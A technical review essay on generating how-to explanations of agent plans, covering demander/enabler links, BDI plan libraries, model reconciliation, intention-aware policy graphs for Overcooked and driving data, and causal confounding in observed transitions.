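Lindner and Olz solve this by asking what would have happened if a fact had been different. Suppose a fact e is true just before action Aₜ in the plan A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁. They call e a demander of Aₜ if, had e been false then, the agent could have skipped Aₜ and still reached the goal using only some or none of the plan's later actions. A precondition that isn't a demander is a proper enabler. After the robot serves the coke, the fridge is empty. If it had still contained a coke, the robot would have had nothing left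 to do, so the empty fridge is a demander of refilling. The program can now explain that serving the coke leaves the fridge empty, so the robot has to refill it. The same test connects the close pass to the apology.

In the soup plan, the chef's lack of a dish is a demander of fetching one, because a chef who already had a dish could go straight to scooping. His empty hands only enable him to fetch it. The difference matters for how-to explanations because it separates steps towards a desire from repairs. Refilling the fridge isn't part of how the robot would serve a coke, although a robot asked how it would serve one might add that it will have to refill the fridge afterwards. If the question is how it would satisfy both instructions, refilling is one of the steps.

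The distinction depends on how the goal is stated, even when the action is the same. When a robot carries a chair from an office into the hallway, its goal may be to have a chair in the hallway, in which case the chair's being in the office only enables the action. If the goal is instead to get the chair out of the office, the chair's being there demands the action.

A program can find causal links quickly, but Lindner and Olz prove that deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, and they expect the computing time to grow exponentially with the length of the plan. In their demonstration, a robot asks someone to open a laboratory door, drives through and asks someone to close it again to keep the noise in. Computing and wording the links for these three steps took only 120 milliseconds.

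The demonstration also shows how much the plan depends on the action descriptions. As printed, the "move" action lacks the precondition that the door be open. This must be a slip, because a planner using that description would send the robot straight at the closed door, and no link would connect opening the door with driving through it.

Another problem that Lindner and Olz raise remains unsolved. If a customer orders coffee with a glass of water, serving either one achieves the goal of having served a drink. Nothing in the plan shows that the coffee is the drink and the water comes with it. They think the robot would need wider knowledge of the world to tell.

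### Plan libraries, logs and behaviour trees

A BDI agent's plan library contains the steps before the agent acts. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot, written in the agent programming language Jason, that brings its owner beer. The steps in the body of its main plan are to get to the fridge, open it, take a beer, close the fridge, get to the owner, hand over the beer and check that the owner has it. "Get to the fridge" is itself a goal with its own plans, so a user can ask how the robot would do that and get a more detailed answer, as with SHRDLU.

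This is nearly a how-to explanation, but it lacks the believed transitions. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpeaX* that the core syntax of AgentSpeak(L), the language Jason is based on, does not include the preconditions and effects of actions. The programmer knows that opening the fridge makes the beer reachable, but the plan contains only the action of opening it. The closest the plan has to an expected result is its final check. For a full answer, someone has to add the effects of each action.

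The answer also depends on the robot's beliefs at the time, because the plan applies only if the robot believes that there is beer in the fridge and that the owner hasn't had too much that day. Otherwise, the robot may have no way to fulfil the request, and reciting the plan would be misleading. If the owner has had too much, a separate plan makes the robot apologise and explain that the health department doesn't allow more than ten beers a day. In the printed code, however, the robot refuses only when the owner has already had *more than* ten, so it would serve an eleventh despite the stated limit. An answer taken from the code would therefore describe the robot's behaviour correctly, unlike one taken from its apology.

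A library contains general recipes, while a log records what the agent did with them. The difference matters most when a plan calls itself, as when the cleaning robot described by Winikoff and colleagues checks one location after another. The library contains the checking plan only once, however many times it runs, but their log records each run as a separate plan instance with its own time and values filled in. If someone asks why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, the program can answer that the robot believed there was garbage at its location at time 2 but not at time 1, and that it was pursuing the goals of taking the garbage and carrying it away. If the robot did not pick up garbage at time 2, the program returns no explanation.

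AgentSpeaX answers only "why?" questions, and its developers translated the cleaning robot's log by hand. But the log records each plan's goal and the steps that followed, so a program could also work from goal to steps to say how the robot disposed of the garbage. That answer would describe only what the robot did, and it may choose a different plan next time, so the plan library is the better source for what it would do. The log is useful for checking whether the robot usually acts that way.

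Behaviour trees, which are common in robotics and video games, store a plan in another readable form. Their leaves are actions and checks, and their branching points control the order in which the agent tries them. At a sequence node, the agent carries out the branches in order and stops if one fails. At a fallback node, it tries them in order until one succeeds. The chef's search for a dish in four cupboards did not fit into a single list, but it can be written as a fallback node with four branches. Like the plan library, though, the tree does not record what each action changes, since a leaf returns only whether it has succeeded, failed or is still running.

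### How much to say

Most of what a program could report about a plan would not interest the listener. Yan and colleagues describe a robot's refusal of a request for beer at three levels of detail. The version for developers has twelve events, including the start of each reasoning cycle and the completion of each internal action. The version for designers omits these internal steps and reports the robot's new goal, the lack of an applicable plan, the plan for dealing with the failure and the message to the owner. The version for the owner has only three events: the robot received a request, found that the daily limit ruled it out and refused.

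Each event at a higher level stands for a pattern of events at the level below. Yan and colleagues also require that if one event explains another at the higher level, the events they stand for are related in the same way at the lower level. This prevents the higher level from showing causal connections that are missing from the lower one. Their prototype produces the two lower levels. For the third, someone must supply the vocabulary of the task, for example from the written scenarios that designers use to agree on what a system should do. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (2026), a short summary of the research, still leaves that level to future work.

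Moving up a level is a safer way to shorten an answer than skipping steps. "I will put the cube on the stack" truthfully covers clearing the cube, lifting it and letting it go, because the robot puts the cube on the stack by doing those things. Links between successive steps don't combine as reliably. Turning on a coffee machine enables pressing its button, and it is fair to skip the button and say that one turns on the machine to get coffee. But the same shortcut wrongly linked serving the coke to having coke in the fridge. Lindner and Olz leave open when skipping steps is acceptable.

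When AgentSpeaX reports that the agent believed an action's preconditions held, it leaves out any that earlier steps had already guaranteed. For example, the chef can scoop out the soup only if he has a dish and the soup is ready. He has just fetched the dish, so AgentSpeaX reports only that he believed the soup was ready.

Cutting too much can make an answer hard to follow. *Explainable agency* (2024), a study of simple and complex explanations, tested shortening explanations by removing the rules that connect premises to a conclusion. The other versions gave these rules in footnotes. Most participants commented that the rules helped, and the study recommends keeping them. Believed transitions serve a similar purpose in a how-to explanation. "Fetch a dish, then go to the pot" is short, but a listener who doesn't know that the soup has to go into a dish can't see why the first step is needed.

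Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence about which details people choose for themselves, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*. They gave 20 people four planning problems, each with its best plan, then added constraints that made the plan worse or the problem impossible and asked the participants to explain why. In one problem, a driver has to take cereals to a grocer and meat to a butcher, and the meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. The driver can visit the grocer first in a refrigerated truck, which means 25 minutes of driving, but has to visit the butcher first in an unrefrigerated one, which means 35.

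A good explanation would mention that the meat spoils. Krarup and colleagues capture this with an abstraction, a version of the problem with some detail or restriction removed. If the meat couldn't spoil, both trucks could take the same route and the difference would disappear, so the spoiling is a cause of the difference.

The participants wrote 160 explanations, and 151 of them (94%) corresponded to at least one abstraction. A high percentage was to be expected, because the researchers extracted an abstraction whenever a participant cited a suitable property of the task, and it is hard to explain a difference without citing one. The kinds of property are more informative. Of the 265 abstractions, 114 were preconditions and 101 were the durations of actions. About 60% of the abstractions removed the difference completely, but 48 were irrelevant, so people's explanations are a better guide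 to which explanations sound natural than to which are true. For example, several people blamed the time a satellite needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do other things at the same time.

Krarup and colleagues recommend minimal explanations. They had expected most people to give a single reason, but 71 explanations contained one abstraction and 80 contained two or more. In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026), they use the findings to speed up an automatic search for such explanations. The study concerns differences between plans, so it doesn't show what people would include when describing one plan, but it does suggest which reasons to attach to a surprising step. For example, "I will go to the butcher first" is much more helpful when followed by "because the meat will spoil after 21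 minutes".

Another approach is to judge an explanation by what a listener could do with it. In *Effective explanations support planning under uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 explanations of how to get somewhere on 24 maps. They scored each by how efficient and reliable the resulting path would be, with a penalty for having to replan. People judged higher-scoring explanations more helpful and navigated better with them. These explanations were directions for the listener to follow. For a listener who only wants to predict or check an agent, the score would have to measure how well she predicts the agent's next step.

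### When the listener has a different picture of the task

The same answer can be too long for one listener and too short for another. MYCIN's developers found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what was known about the patient and what had already come up. In 1980, Jerry Wallis began a prototype that rated the complexity of each rule and concept and the importance of each concept, and used these ratings to fit explanations to the user's expertise and the detail wanted. This works when the listener only lacks some of the program's knowledge, but it doesn't help when her beliefs conflict with that knowledge.

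Krarup and colleagues credit Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) with treating explanation as model reconciliation, in which the agent points out differences between its own model of the task and the listener's. Suppose a robot says that it will fetch the key, open the storeroom and take the flour. The listener thinks the storeroom is unlocked, so she sees no reason to fetch the key. The robot needs to tell her that the door is locked, because repeating the steps or describing them in more detail won't help.

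To find that fact, the robot needs the plan, its own model and an estimate of the listener's model. Suppose the listener's model lacks three facts that the robot knows: the door is locked, someone has painted the storeroom and there is less sugar than usual. The robot can add each fact separately to the listener's model and test whether the plan then makes sense. Knowing about the paint or the sugar doesn't explain the key, but knowing about the lock makes the whole plan reasonable, so the robot can mention only the lock. If no single fact were enough, it could try pairs and then larger sets.

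The right length for an explanation therefore depends on how the listener's model differs from the robot's, not just on the number of steps in the plan. A listener who shares the robot's model may need no explanation of a twenty-step plan, while someone who doesn't may need several corrections for a plan with only two steps.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) tested the idea with maps. Participants played a commander who evaluated a robot's routes and could ask for explanations in the form of differences between the models. Each saw 12 maps and lost a few points for asking, which gave them a reason to ask only when unsure. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book on the same approach, describes a study of this kind in which most participants correctly judged whether the robot's plans were valid and optimal. Most also found the explanations useful and easy to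 understand. But the 2018 study warned participants about incorrect plans and showed them none. If the study in the book also showed none, participants could have judged validity correctly by simply trusting the robot. A stronger test would include bad plans, to see whether the explanations help people reject them.

The estimate of the listener's model is the weakest part of the method. A robot can read its own model, but it has to guess the listener's from what she says and does. If it guesses wrong, it will correct a mistake she hasn't made. The method also assumes that the agent's model is right. If the robot believes the storeroom is locked and the listener has just unlocked it, the robot's explanation will be false, and its own model is the one that needs correcting.

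## Working out the answer from observed behaviour

An opaque agent has no plan that an observer can look up, but the observer may have a record of the situations the agent has been in, what it did in each and what happened next. A policy graph turns this record into a simple model that a program can search for a how-to explanation. The method began with *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017), which developed algorithms that let a robot summarise its own control policy and answer questions from the people working beside it. The policy could be hand-written rules or come from reinforcement learning. A typical answer is that the robot moves north when it has the part and is south of the delivery area. From this, a co-worker knows when to expect the movement, but not its purpose or what the robot will do next. Gimenez-Abalos and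 colleagues supplied this missing information by adding desires and intentions to the graph.

### From a record to a graph

The recorded states are too detailed to count, so a function called a discretiser replaces each one with a short list of facts. In Overcooked, the list covers what the chef is holding, the state of each pot, the next move towards each kind of item, what the partner is holding and the partner's compass direction from the chef. In a kitchen with one pot, these facts have nearly four million possible combinations. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built their graphs from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps, which gives at most 600,000 observations. The method therefore works only because most combinations never occur. For example, a chef's position largely determines the next move towards every item.

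The rest is counting. If N(s) is the number of visits to a state s, N(s, a) the number of times the agent did a there, and N(s, a, s′) the number of times s′ came next, then

P(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

P(s′ | a, s) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

Suppose the record contains 200 visits to a state where the chef holds a dish and faces a finished pot. If he interacted on 150 of them, the probability of interacting is 0.75. If 120 of those 150 interactions led to the same next state, the probability of that transition is 0.8. The graph has a node for each state in the record and an edge for each action and result.

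An engineer can trace every number in the graph back to particular moments in particular games. But the numbers describe what followed an action, which the action didn't always cause. They are also an observer's estimates, which the agent may not share.

How well the graph explains the agent depends heavily on which facts the discretiser keeps. In the 2024 preprint, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues imagine an agent at a traffic light that goes up only on green. If the description doesn't distinguish green from yellow, the graph shows an agent that sometimes goes up and sometimes goes left for no apparent reason. Yet this graph scores better on entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable the next action is, than one that separates green from the other two colours. Green is rare in the example, so confusing it with yellow adds little to the average unpredictability, even though green is the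 only colour that matters for the agent's reward.

A more informative check is to use the graph to play the game, choosing each action with the probability recorded for the current state. In the preprint, one agent and its partner scored an average of 108 in the divided Random 0 kitchen. With a chef controlled by the graph in the agent's place, the score fell to zero when the descriptions omitted the partner's position, if the minus signs in the results mean losses, as the discussion implies. When the descriptions included the position, the chef scored as well as the original agent.

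### The intention value

The observer also has to supply the desires, each a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩ of states and a successful action. As a quick first test of a desire, the observer can use the graph to add up how often the agent is in S_d and how often it does a_d there. In the preprint, some agents never performed the supposedly desirable action.

This test covers only the moment of success, and an agent spends most of its time elsewhere. The intention value extends it to every other state. For a desire d and a state s, it is the probability that the agent will fulfil d at some point after being in s:

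I_d(s) = Σ P(q) · P(a_d | last state of q)

The sum runs over every sequence q of actions and states that leads from s to a state in S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way. Here P(q) is the usual product of action and transition probabilities:

P(q) = Π P(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | aₜ, sₜ)

For example, a chef is holding soup in state s₀. He walks to the serving tile (action a) with probability 0.8, or puts the soup down and forgets about it (action b) with probability 0.2. Walking leads to s₁, where his partner is close by, with probability 0.9, and to s₂, where his partner is far away, with probability 0.1. The chef serves the soup with probability 0.6 in s₁ and 0.9 in s₂, and otherwise gives up.

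| Route from s₀ | Probability of the route | Probability of serving at its end | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then s₁ | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.432 |
| a, then s₂ | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 |
| b, then a dead end | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The intention to serve at s₀ is the total of the last column, 0.504.

Listing every route is impossible when the agent can go round in circles, so the program works backwards. It sets all intention values to zero, then sets the value of each state in S_d to the probability that the agent does a_d there. In the example, s₁ gets 0.6 and s₂ gets 0.9. The program then passes each amount back to the states that lead there, multiplied by the probability of that move. State s₀ receives 0.72 × 0.6 from s₁ and 0.08 × 0.9 from s₂, which again makes 0.504. If any states led to s₀, the program would pass these amounts back to them too.

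Suppose a different chef waits half the time and walks to the tile half the time, and always serves once he is there. The waiting state leads back to itself, so it receives 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125 and so on. The program stops passing amounts back once they fall below a cut-off, usually 0.0001 in the preprint, and by then the total is 0.9999. The cut-off makes little difference here, but it can remove a slow route entirely. If the chef walked to the tile only once in 20,000 steps and otherwise waited, he would still get there eventually, but the program would give the waiting state an intention of zero.

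In that extreme case, zero may be the more useful answer, because the definition has no deadline. A chef who delays serving for 1,000 steps has the same intention value as one who serves at once, even though the game ends after 400 steps.

When the program passes an amount back to a state in S_d, it leaves out the cases in which the agent did a_d there. Otherwise it would add the second soup to the first, and the result would be the expected number of soups instead of a probability.

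### The commitment threshold

An intention value of 0.05 is too low to justify saying that a chef intends to serve, so the observer chooses a commitment threshold C. The agent counts as having an intention only in states where the value is at least C. When asked what the agent intends to do, the program lists the desires that reach the threshold.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure the effect of this choice with two numbers. The attributed intention probability is the share of the agent's time spent in states that reach the threshold, which measures how much of the behaviour the graph can explain. The expected intention is the average intention value in those states, which indicates how reliable the explanations should be.

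In 100 runs of the worked example, the chef makes 100 visits to s₀, about 72 to s₁, 8 to s₂ and 20 to the dead end. With a threshold of 0.5, every state but the dead end qualifies. According to the graph, he then has an intention 90% of the time, and the average value is 0.56. Raising the threshold to 0.55 removes s₀, and the figures become 40% and 0.63. At 0.7, only s₂ is left, and the figures become 4% and 0.9.

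Neither number is very informative without the other. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested a chef that picked its actions at random. Its expected intention was high, because in a few states even random moves soon put an onion in a pot, but it was in those states less than 0.1% of the time.

The expected intention is also an average of the graph's own predictions, not a test on new games, so it matches the agent's real success rate only if the short list of facts contains everything that affects what happens next. If a chef's behaviour depends on something the discretiser dropped, the graph can assign a high probability to a wrong prediction.

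### Two ways to answer "how?"

Two short algorithms produce the single optimistic path and the randomly sampled paths, respectively. If the current state is in S_d, the first algorithm returns a_d and stops. Otherwise it compares the intention values of every state that has ever followed the current state, moves to the state with the highest value, extends the answer with the action and the expected changes, and repeats.

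In the worked example, the states that can follow s₀ have values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0. The algorithm picks s₂, so the chef answers that he will walk to the serving tile, find his partner far away and serve the soup. This sequence happens only 7.2% of the time. He is six times as likely to serve with his partner standing next to him. The actions in the answer are right, but the agent should expect the believed transition only once in ten attempts.

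Optimism about the agent's own actions is easy to defend, because the question is how it would fulfil the desire, not whether it will. Optimism is harder to defend for things the agent doesn't control, such as where the chef's partner stands. The same rule can also put the wrong action in the answer. Suppose a third action led to a state with an intention of 0.95 once in a thousand attempts and to a dead end otherwise. The algorithm would choose it over walking to the tile, because it checks only whether a result appears in the record, not how likely it is.

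Small samples make this worse. If a state appears only once in the record and the agent served from it, the state's intention value is 1. The algorithm ranks it above a state from which the agent served 900 times in 1,000, which biases the answer towards the parts of the graph with the least evidence.

A better rule would choose the action with the highest average intention afterwards and then state that action's most probable result. Walking scores 0.63 and putting the soup down scores 0, so the answer would be to walk to the tile, with the partner close by. This rule would still need a way to handle retries, because the most probable result of a difficult action may be that nothing changes. Another option is to return the most probable successful route, which would go through s₁ here, but that rule fails for the chef searching four cupboards.

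The second algorithm samples routes at random, using the probabilities in the graph. It labels a route a success when the route reaches a state in S_d and a failure when the intention value falls below the threshold.

However, the labels are misleading. In the worked example, both s₁ and s₂ are in S_d, so a run counts as a success as soon as the chef reaches the tile. About 80 runs in 100 would be labelled successes, although the chef serves in only about 50. The threshold can cause the opposite error. If the threshold is 0.5, a run that enters a state with a value of 0.4 counts as a failure, although the agent would succeed from there four times in ten. Continuing each run until the agent serves, gives up or runs out of time would correct both errors.

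The first algorithm also ignores whether the agent would perform the final action. Suppose one chef brings soup to the serving tile but serves it on only 1 in 20 visits, and otherwise puts it on the counter for good. The answer for him ends with "interact", exactly as it would for a chef who serves every time. Another chef might usually step back from the tile, then return and serve later. His intention value at the tile is 1, but he still seldom takes "interact" there. A listener can't tell either of them from the chef who serves every time unless the answer includes P(a_d | s) for its last state.

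Ties in intention value are a more technical problem. Outside S_d, a state's intention value is the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities, so the best successor's value can equal the current state's but can't be lower. For the chef who waits half the time before walking to the tile, waiting and standing at the tile both have a true value of 1. An algorithm that broke this tie the wrong way would output "wait" forever, and the published version doesn't track which states it has visited.

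The cut-off in the backward calculation happens to prevent this. Some probability is lost on each trip round a loop, so the waiting state ends up with 0.9999 and the tile with 1. A program that calculated the values exactly would give both states 1, so it should break ties in favour of the state with the fewest steps left.

### The Overcooked results

The 2025 experiment used three pairs of agents in the Simple and Random 0 kitchens. The agents in the first pair learned together by reinforcement learning. In the second, one agent imitated recorded human play and the other learned to work with it. The third pair was a baseline that replaced one member of the first pair with the random chef. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues stopped training before the agents reached their best performance, so some of the behaviour was erratic. The three pairs averaged about 388, 251 and 22 in Simple, and 395,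 108 and 8 in Random 0.

The researchers proposed three desires: to start cooking by putting an onion in an empty pot, to add an onion to a pot that already has one or two, and to serve soup. They used a threshold of 0.5. In Simple, the first pair included the cook that never served. The second pair divided the work similarly, but its imitator occasionally served too. According to the preprint, the graphs yielded an intention for the serving agents only about 15% of the time, because these agents seemed idle while waiting for soup.

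In Random 0, one agent from the first pair had an intention 77% of the time, with an expected intention of 91%. Its counterpart in the second pair had an intention far less often, and spent 80% of its time waiting for onions because its partner was slow to pass them over the counter.

The chefs on the left of that kitchen appeared to have no intentions because they can't reach a pot or the serving tile, so they could never fulfil any of the three desires. This result comes from a gap in the list of desires and isn't evidence that the chefs lack intentions. The preprint suggests adding a desire to put an onion or a plate on the counter.

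The graphs also showed that, in another layout described only in the preprint, the imitator did all the work in the second pair. The pair scored 102, but the agent that had learned to work with the imitator was never in a position to fulfil any of the desires.

The four-step answer about serving soup (Interact, Right, Down, Interact) comes from the graph of the agent that learned alongside the imitator. In the starting state, State 11, the partner is to the southwest and the intention value is 0.505. The value rises to 0.82, 0.89 and 1.0 after the first three actions. By the last state, the agent always goes on to serve.

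The starting value is low because the agent often leaves the delivery to its partner. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues trace this to the partner's habit of picking up a dish. If the agent then takes the soup, the partner is stuck with a dish it can't use and stops cooking. A threshold of 0.51 would have been enough for the graph to show no intention to serve in this state, but the how-to explanation would have stayed the same, because the first algorithm doesn't use the threshold.

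The value of 0.82 after the first action is puzzling, because Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also report that interacting in State 11 raises the intention to serve by 0.08, which would bring it to only about 0.585. The algorithm's optimism could explain the difference if 0.82 is the value for the best of several possible results. But the 2024 preprint lists the same four actions, changes and values for a different state in a different graph. There the agent is in State 84, where its intention starts at 0.82 and interacting adds only 0.01, so the figures agree.

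The 2024 example came from a discretiser that left out the partner. The 2025 states include the partner's position and what it is holding, but neither changes in the published answer. The researchers seem to have carried the answer over from the preprint. If they did, the four actions may still be a correct way to serve from State 11, but the values printed beside them belong to a different graph.

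The two starting values, 0.82 and 0.505, can both be right. The 0.82 comes from a graph that ignores the partner, so it averages over everywhere the partner might be. The 0.505 comes from the later graph, for a situation in which the partner is near the dishes. The same agent could serve 82% of the time in general and 50.5% in that situation. An intention value depends on how the observer describes the state, so it shouldn't be quoted without that description.

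The preprint also follows the intention values through a single game in Random 0. They all stay low between steps 200 and 280, while both pots are full of soup and the chef needs a plate but his partner keeps passing him onions. After step 300 he has soup and is next to the serving tile, but an onion is on the counter in front of him. He alternates between trying to interact with it and turning to face another direction. This situation never came up in the 1,500 games used to build the graph, so the graph has no node for it and can't be used to explain how he would serve the soup.

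### Answers about driving

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to city traffic, which is much less orderly than a kitchen with six actions. It used 830 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recordings made by a sensor-equipped car. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds and has two frames per second. The paper describes the car as autonomous, but people drove it during the recordings, so the graph is a model of human drivers.

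Each state consists of eleven facts, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and whether a pedestrian or crosswalk is ahead. The researchers had to infer the actions, such as braking or turning left, from the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle. Any of several actions can now fulfil a desire; for example, the car can let a pedestrian cross by braking or stopping. The researchers also defined unsafe desires, such as ignoring a stop sign, to find out how often the car behaved as if it had them.

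With a threshold of 0.5, the graph yielded an intention for the car 75.7% of the time, with an expected intention of 92.0%. Lane keeping accounts for much of both figures, because cars do it most of the time. The intention to let pedestrians use a crosswalk appeared only 1.0% of the time, with an expected intention of 83.6%. Unsafe intentions appeared 6.2% of the time, and the most common was to ignore a stop sign, at 3.2%.

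Some results reflect the data more than the driving. NuScenes doesn't record the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers treated every light as red, and a car that correctly drove through on green appeared to abandon its intention to stop. At night, the car showed no intention of either obeying or ignoring a stop sign. Montese and colleagues suggest that the night scenes may come from areas without stop signs, or that the labels or the car's vision may be at fault. In one scene, the intention to change lanes appeared later than it should have, which they traced to a lane divider missing from the map.

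In the same scene, the car is moving into the lane on its left when another car cuts in without signalling, and the first car brakes almost to a halt. At that moment, the graph gives it an intention value of 0.589 for changing lanes to the right. Although the car actually braked, the program's how-to explanation for that lane change is a single step, accelerating while turning right, after which the wheels will point right and the intention value will be 1.0.

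The program's answers to "why?" show that this step was optimistic. To produce them, the program compares the intention values before and after an action. According to the graph, accelerating to the right has only a 0.2 probability of raising the intention by 0.411, from 0.589 to 1.0, yet the how-to explanation presents this as the expected result. The explanation for braking is even weaker, with a 0.2 probability of raising the intention to change lanes to the *left* by 0.008. Montese and colleagues conclude that the car was probably pursuing a desire missing from their list, such as avoiding a collision. They are surely right, and the example shows that a sensible driver can look aimless when the list of desires is incomplete.

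The program also gives a six-step answer to how the car would get back to keeping its lane. The steps are to accelerate to the right twice, accelerate straight ahead, accelerate to the right again, turn right and brake. The intention value is 0.486 after both the second and the third step, so the third makes no measurable progress. The fourth step depends on whatever is in front of the car no longer being there. If that is another car, a driver who took this answer as advice would be relying on something she couldn't control.

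### Trying and being able to

An intention value, like the probability of a single sequence, depends on both the agent's choices and the world's responses. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), an outline of doctoral research, proposes comparing the intention value with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it were free to choose every action until it fulfilled the desire.

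In the worked example, the chef could always walk to the tile and always serve, so his potential intention at s₀ is 1. His actual value is 0.504, and the difference comes entirely from his own choices. If a partner blocked him half the time whatever he did, his potential intention would be 0.5, and an actual value of 0.5 would mean he was doing all he could.

The work is still in progress, and the calculation will be sensitive to sparse data. A policy graph contains only the actions the agent has taken in each state, so a chef who has never tried the quickest route will seem less capable than he is. Because the calculation takes the highest value, it also favours rarely tried actions that happened to turn out well, as the first "how" algorithm does.

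Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, measures intention against the worst the agent could do as well as the best. Let P_max be the highest probability of reaching a goal under any policy, P_min the lowest, and P the probability under the agent's own policy. The thesis defines two quantities:

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

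Agency is how much the agent's choices can affect the outcome, and the quotient is how much of that influence the agent uses in favour of the goal. At s₀ in the worked example, the chef can ensure either that he serves or that he doesn't, so his agency is 1 and the quotient equals the intention value, 0.504.

The two measures give different results when the goal is likely to be achieved whatever the agent does. Suppose the chef's partner is reliable, so a soup will reach the customer with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, depending on what the chef does, and under the chef's policy the probability is 0.87. If the desire were that the soup gets served, he would count as having a strong intention in a policy graph with a threshold of 0.5. But his quotient is only 0.2, and with an agency of 0.1 there is little evidence for or against the intention.

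Cano Córdoba designed the measure for judging responsibility after an accident. In the main example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a wet road, where a parked truck has blocked the view. Cano Córdoba draws a conclusion only if the average agency is at least 0.5. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counts as evidence of intention, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. Over the moments before the collision, the car's quotient was 0.73 and its agency only 0.18, so there was not enough evidence for a conclusion.

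The right answer was known because Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The measure was cautious rather than wrong, since the car could do little on the slippery road to change what happened, and its behaviour therefore revealed little about its aim. The next step in the method is to gather more evidence from similar scenes, varying factors such as how slippery the road is and whether the truck blocks the view.

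These calculations need a model of the environment as well as a record of behaviour. To find P_max and P_min, Cano Córdoba used a model of the street with about 120,000 states. The model gives the outcome of every action in every state, including actions the car would never take. The choice of policies to compare also affects the result. The thesis excludes policies under which the car stops when there is no pedestrian within 15 metres, because otherwise the safest policy would be never to move.

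The quotient doesn't include a list of steps. The policy that achieves P_max could supply one, but those steps would be the best way to reach the goal, which may not be the way the agent would choose.

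## Whether the stated transitions are causes

A policy graph only counts what followed each action, so it doesn't show that the action caused the change. Something the agent saw may explain both its action and the result, or somebody else may have brought about the change. Yet listeners naturally take a how-to explanation such as "I will turn on the hob, and the water will boil" as a statement of cause and effect, and anyone who follows the steps relies on that reading.

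### Chosen and imposed actions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes what follows a chosen action from what follows an imposed one. The transition probability in a policy graph, P(s′ | a, s), covers only the occasions when the agent chose a. P(s′ | do(a), s) is the probability of s′ coming next when someone imposes a in state s, whatever the agent would have chosen. A person following instructions needs to know this second probability.

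*Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* illustrates the difference with stained fingers. A doctor can use the stains to predict lung cancer because they suggest the person smokes, but scrubbing them off would not change the risk.

The two probabilities agree if the agent chose its action using only the information in s. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people playing Atari video games. The players know only what they see and hear, so a record of the picture and sound includes everything about the game that guided them. The probabilities can differ when the description omits a confounder, a fact that influences both the action and its result.

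### The locked door

Suppose an agent often comes to a door that is locked half the time. The agent can see whether the door is locked, and presses the handle only when it's unlocked. The observer describes the state as "at the closed door", leaving out whether the door is locked.

In 200 visits, the agent presses the handle 100 times, and the door opens every time. It turns away on the other 100 visits. The policy graph therefore gives pressing the handle a 100% chance of opening the door, and the how-to explanation is "I will press the handle, and the door will open." A person who copied this plan would press the handle on every visit and fail half the time.

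If u stands for the omitted fact, the probability she needs is

P(s′ | do(a), s) = Σ P(u | s) · P(s′ | a, s, u)

where the sum runs over the possible values of u. Here that is 0.5 × 1 for the unlocked door plus 0.5 × 0 for the locked one, or 0.5. The zero comes from general knowledge about locks, because the agent never pressed the handle of a locked door.

The error arises because the agent can see the lock. If the agent couldn't see it either and pressed the handle every time, the door would open on half of the recorded attempts, which is the right figure for someone copying the agent.

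Confounding can also make the worse of two actions look better. In an example from Gasse and colleagues, a door has two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A person who can see the colour presses A 90% of the time on red and 40% of the time on green, so the door opens after 77% of her presses of A and 80% of her presses of B. A colour-blind observer would conclude that B is slightly better, but always pressing A would work 60% of the time and always pressing B only 40%.

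They also imagine a robot learning to drive from people who can see further than its camera. The people brake when they notice someone waiting to cross, and the pedestrian enters the camera's view only after stepping in front of the car. The robot might conclude that braking makes pedestrians appear, and that it can avoid collisions by never braking. The policy graph that Montese and colleagues built from city traffic could contain similar errors, because the drivers saw much more of the street than its eleven facts describe.

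### The pot in the Overcooked answer

The published answer about serving soup contains a different kind of mistake. The relevant facts, taken from the changes that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues list for each step in their 2024 preprint, are these:

| | Chef holds | Next move towards the pot | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | dish | interact | finished soup |
| After "interact" | soup | interact | empty |
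| After "right" | soup | left | empty |
| After "down" | soup | left | one or two onions |

The pot starts to fill while the chef is walking down with soup in his hands, so the onion must have come from his partner.

The preprint's answer is based on state descriptions that omit the partner, so the graph can record the onion's arrival only under the chef's own action. If the descriptions included what the partner is holding, the same step would also show an onion leaving the partner's hands.

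The chef's step down couldn't have influenced the partner's decision either, since both chefs act at the same moment. His previous step, to the right, may have influenced it, because it freed the only floor tile in this kitchen that borders the pot. If any of his steps helped to fill the pot, it was that one, but the answer lists the change in the pot under the step down.

Replacing P(s′ | a, s) with P(s′ | do(a), s) wouldn't remove the mistake. If the partner was about to add an onion, the pot would still start to fill when the chef was forced to walk down. To find the effect of walking down, an experimenter has to compare it with another action, such as staying put. If the pot is equally likely to fill in both cases, walking down has no average effect on whether it fills.

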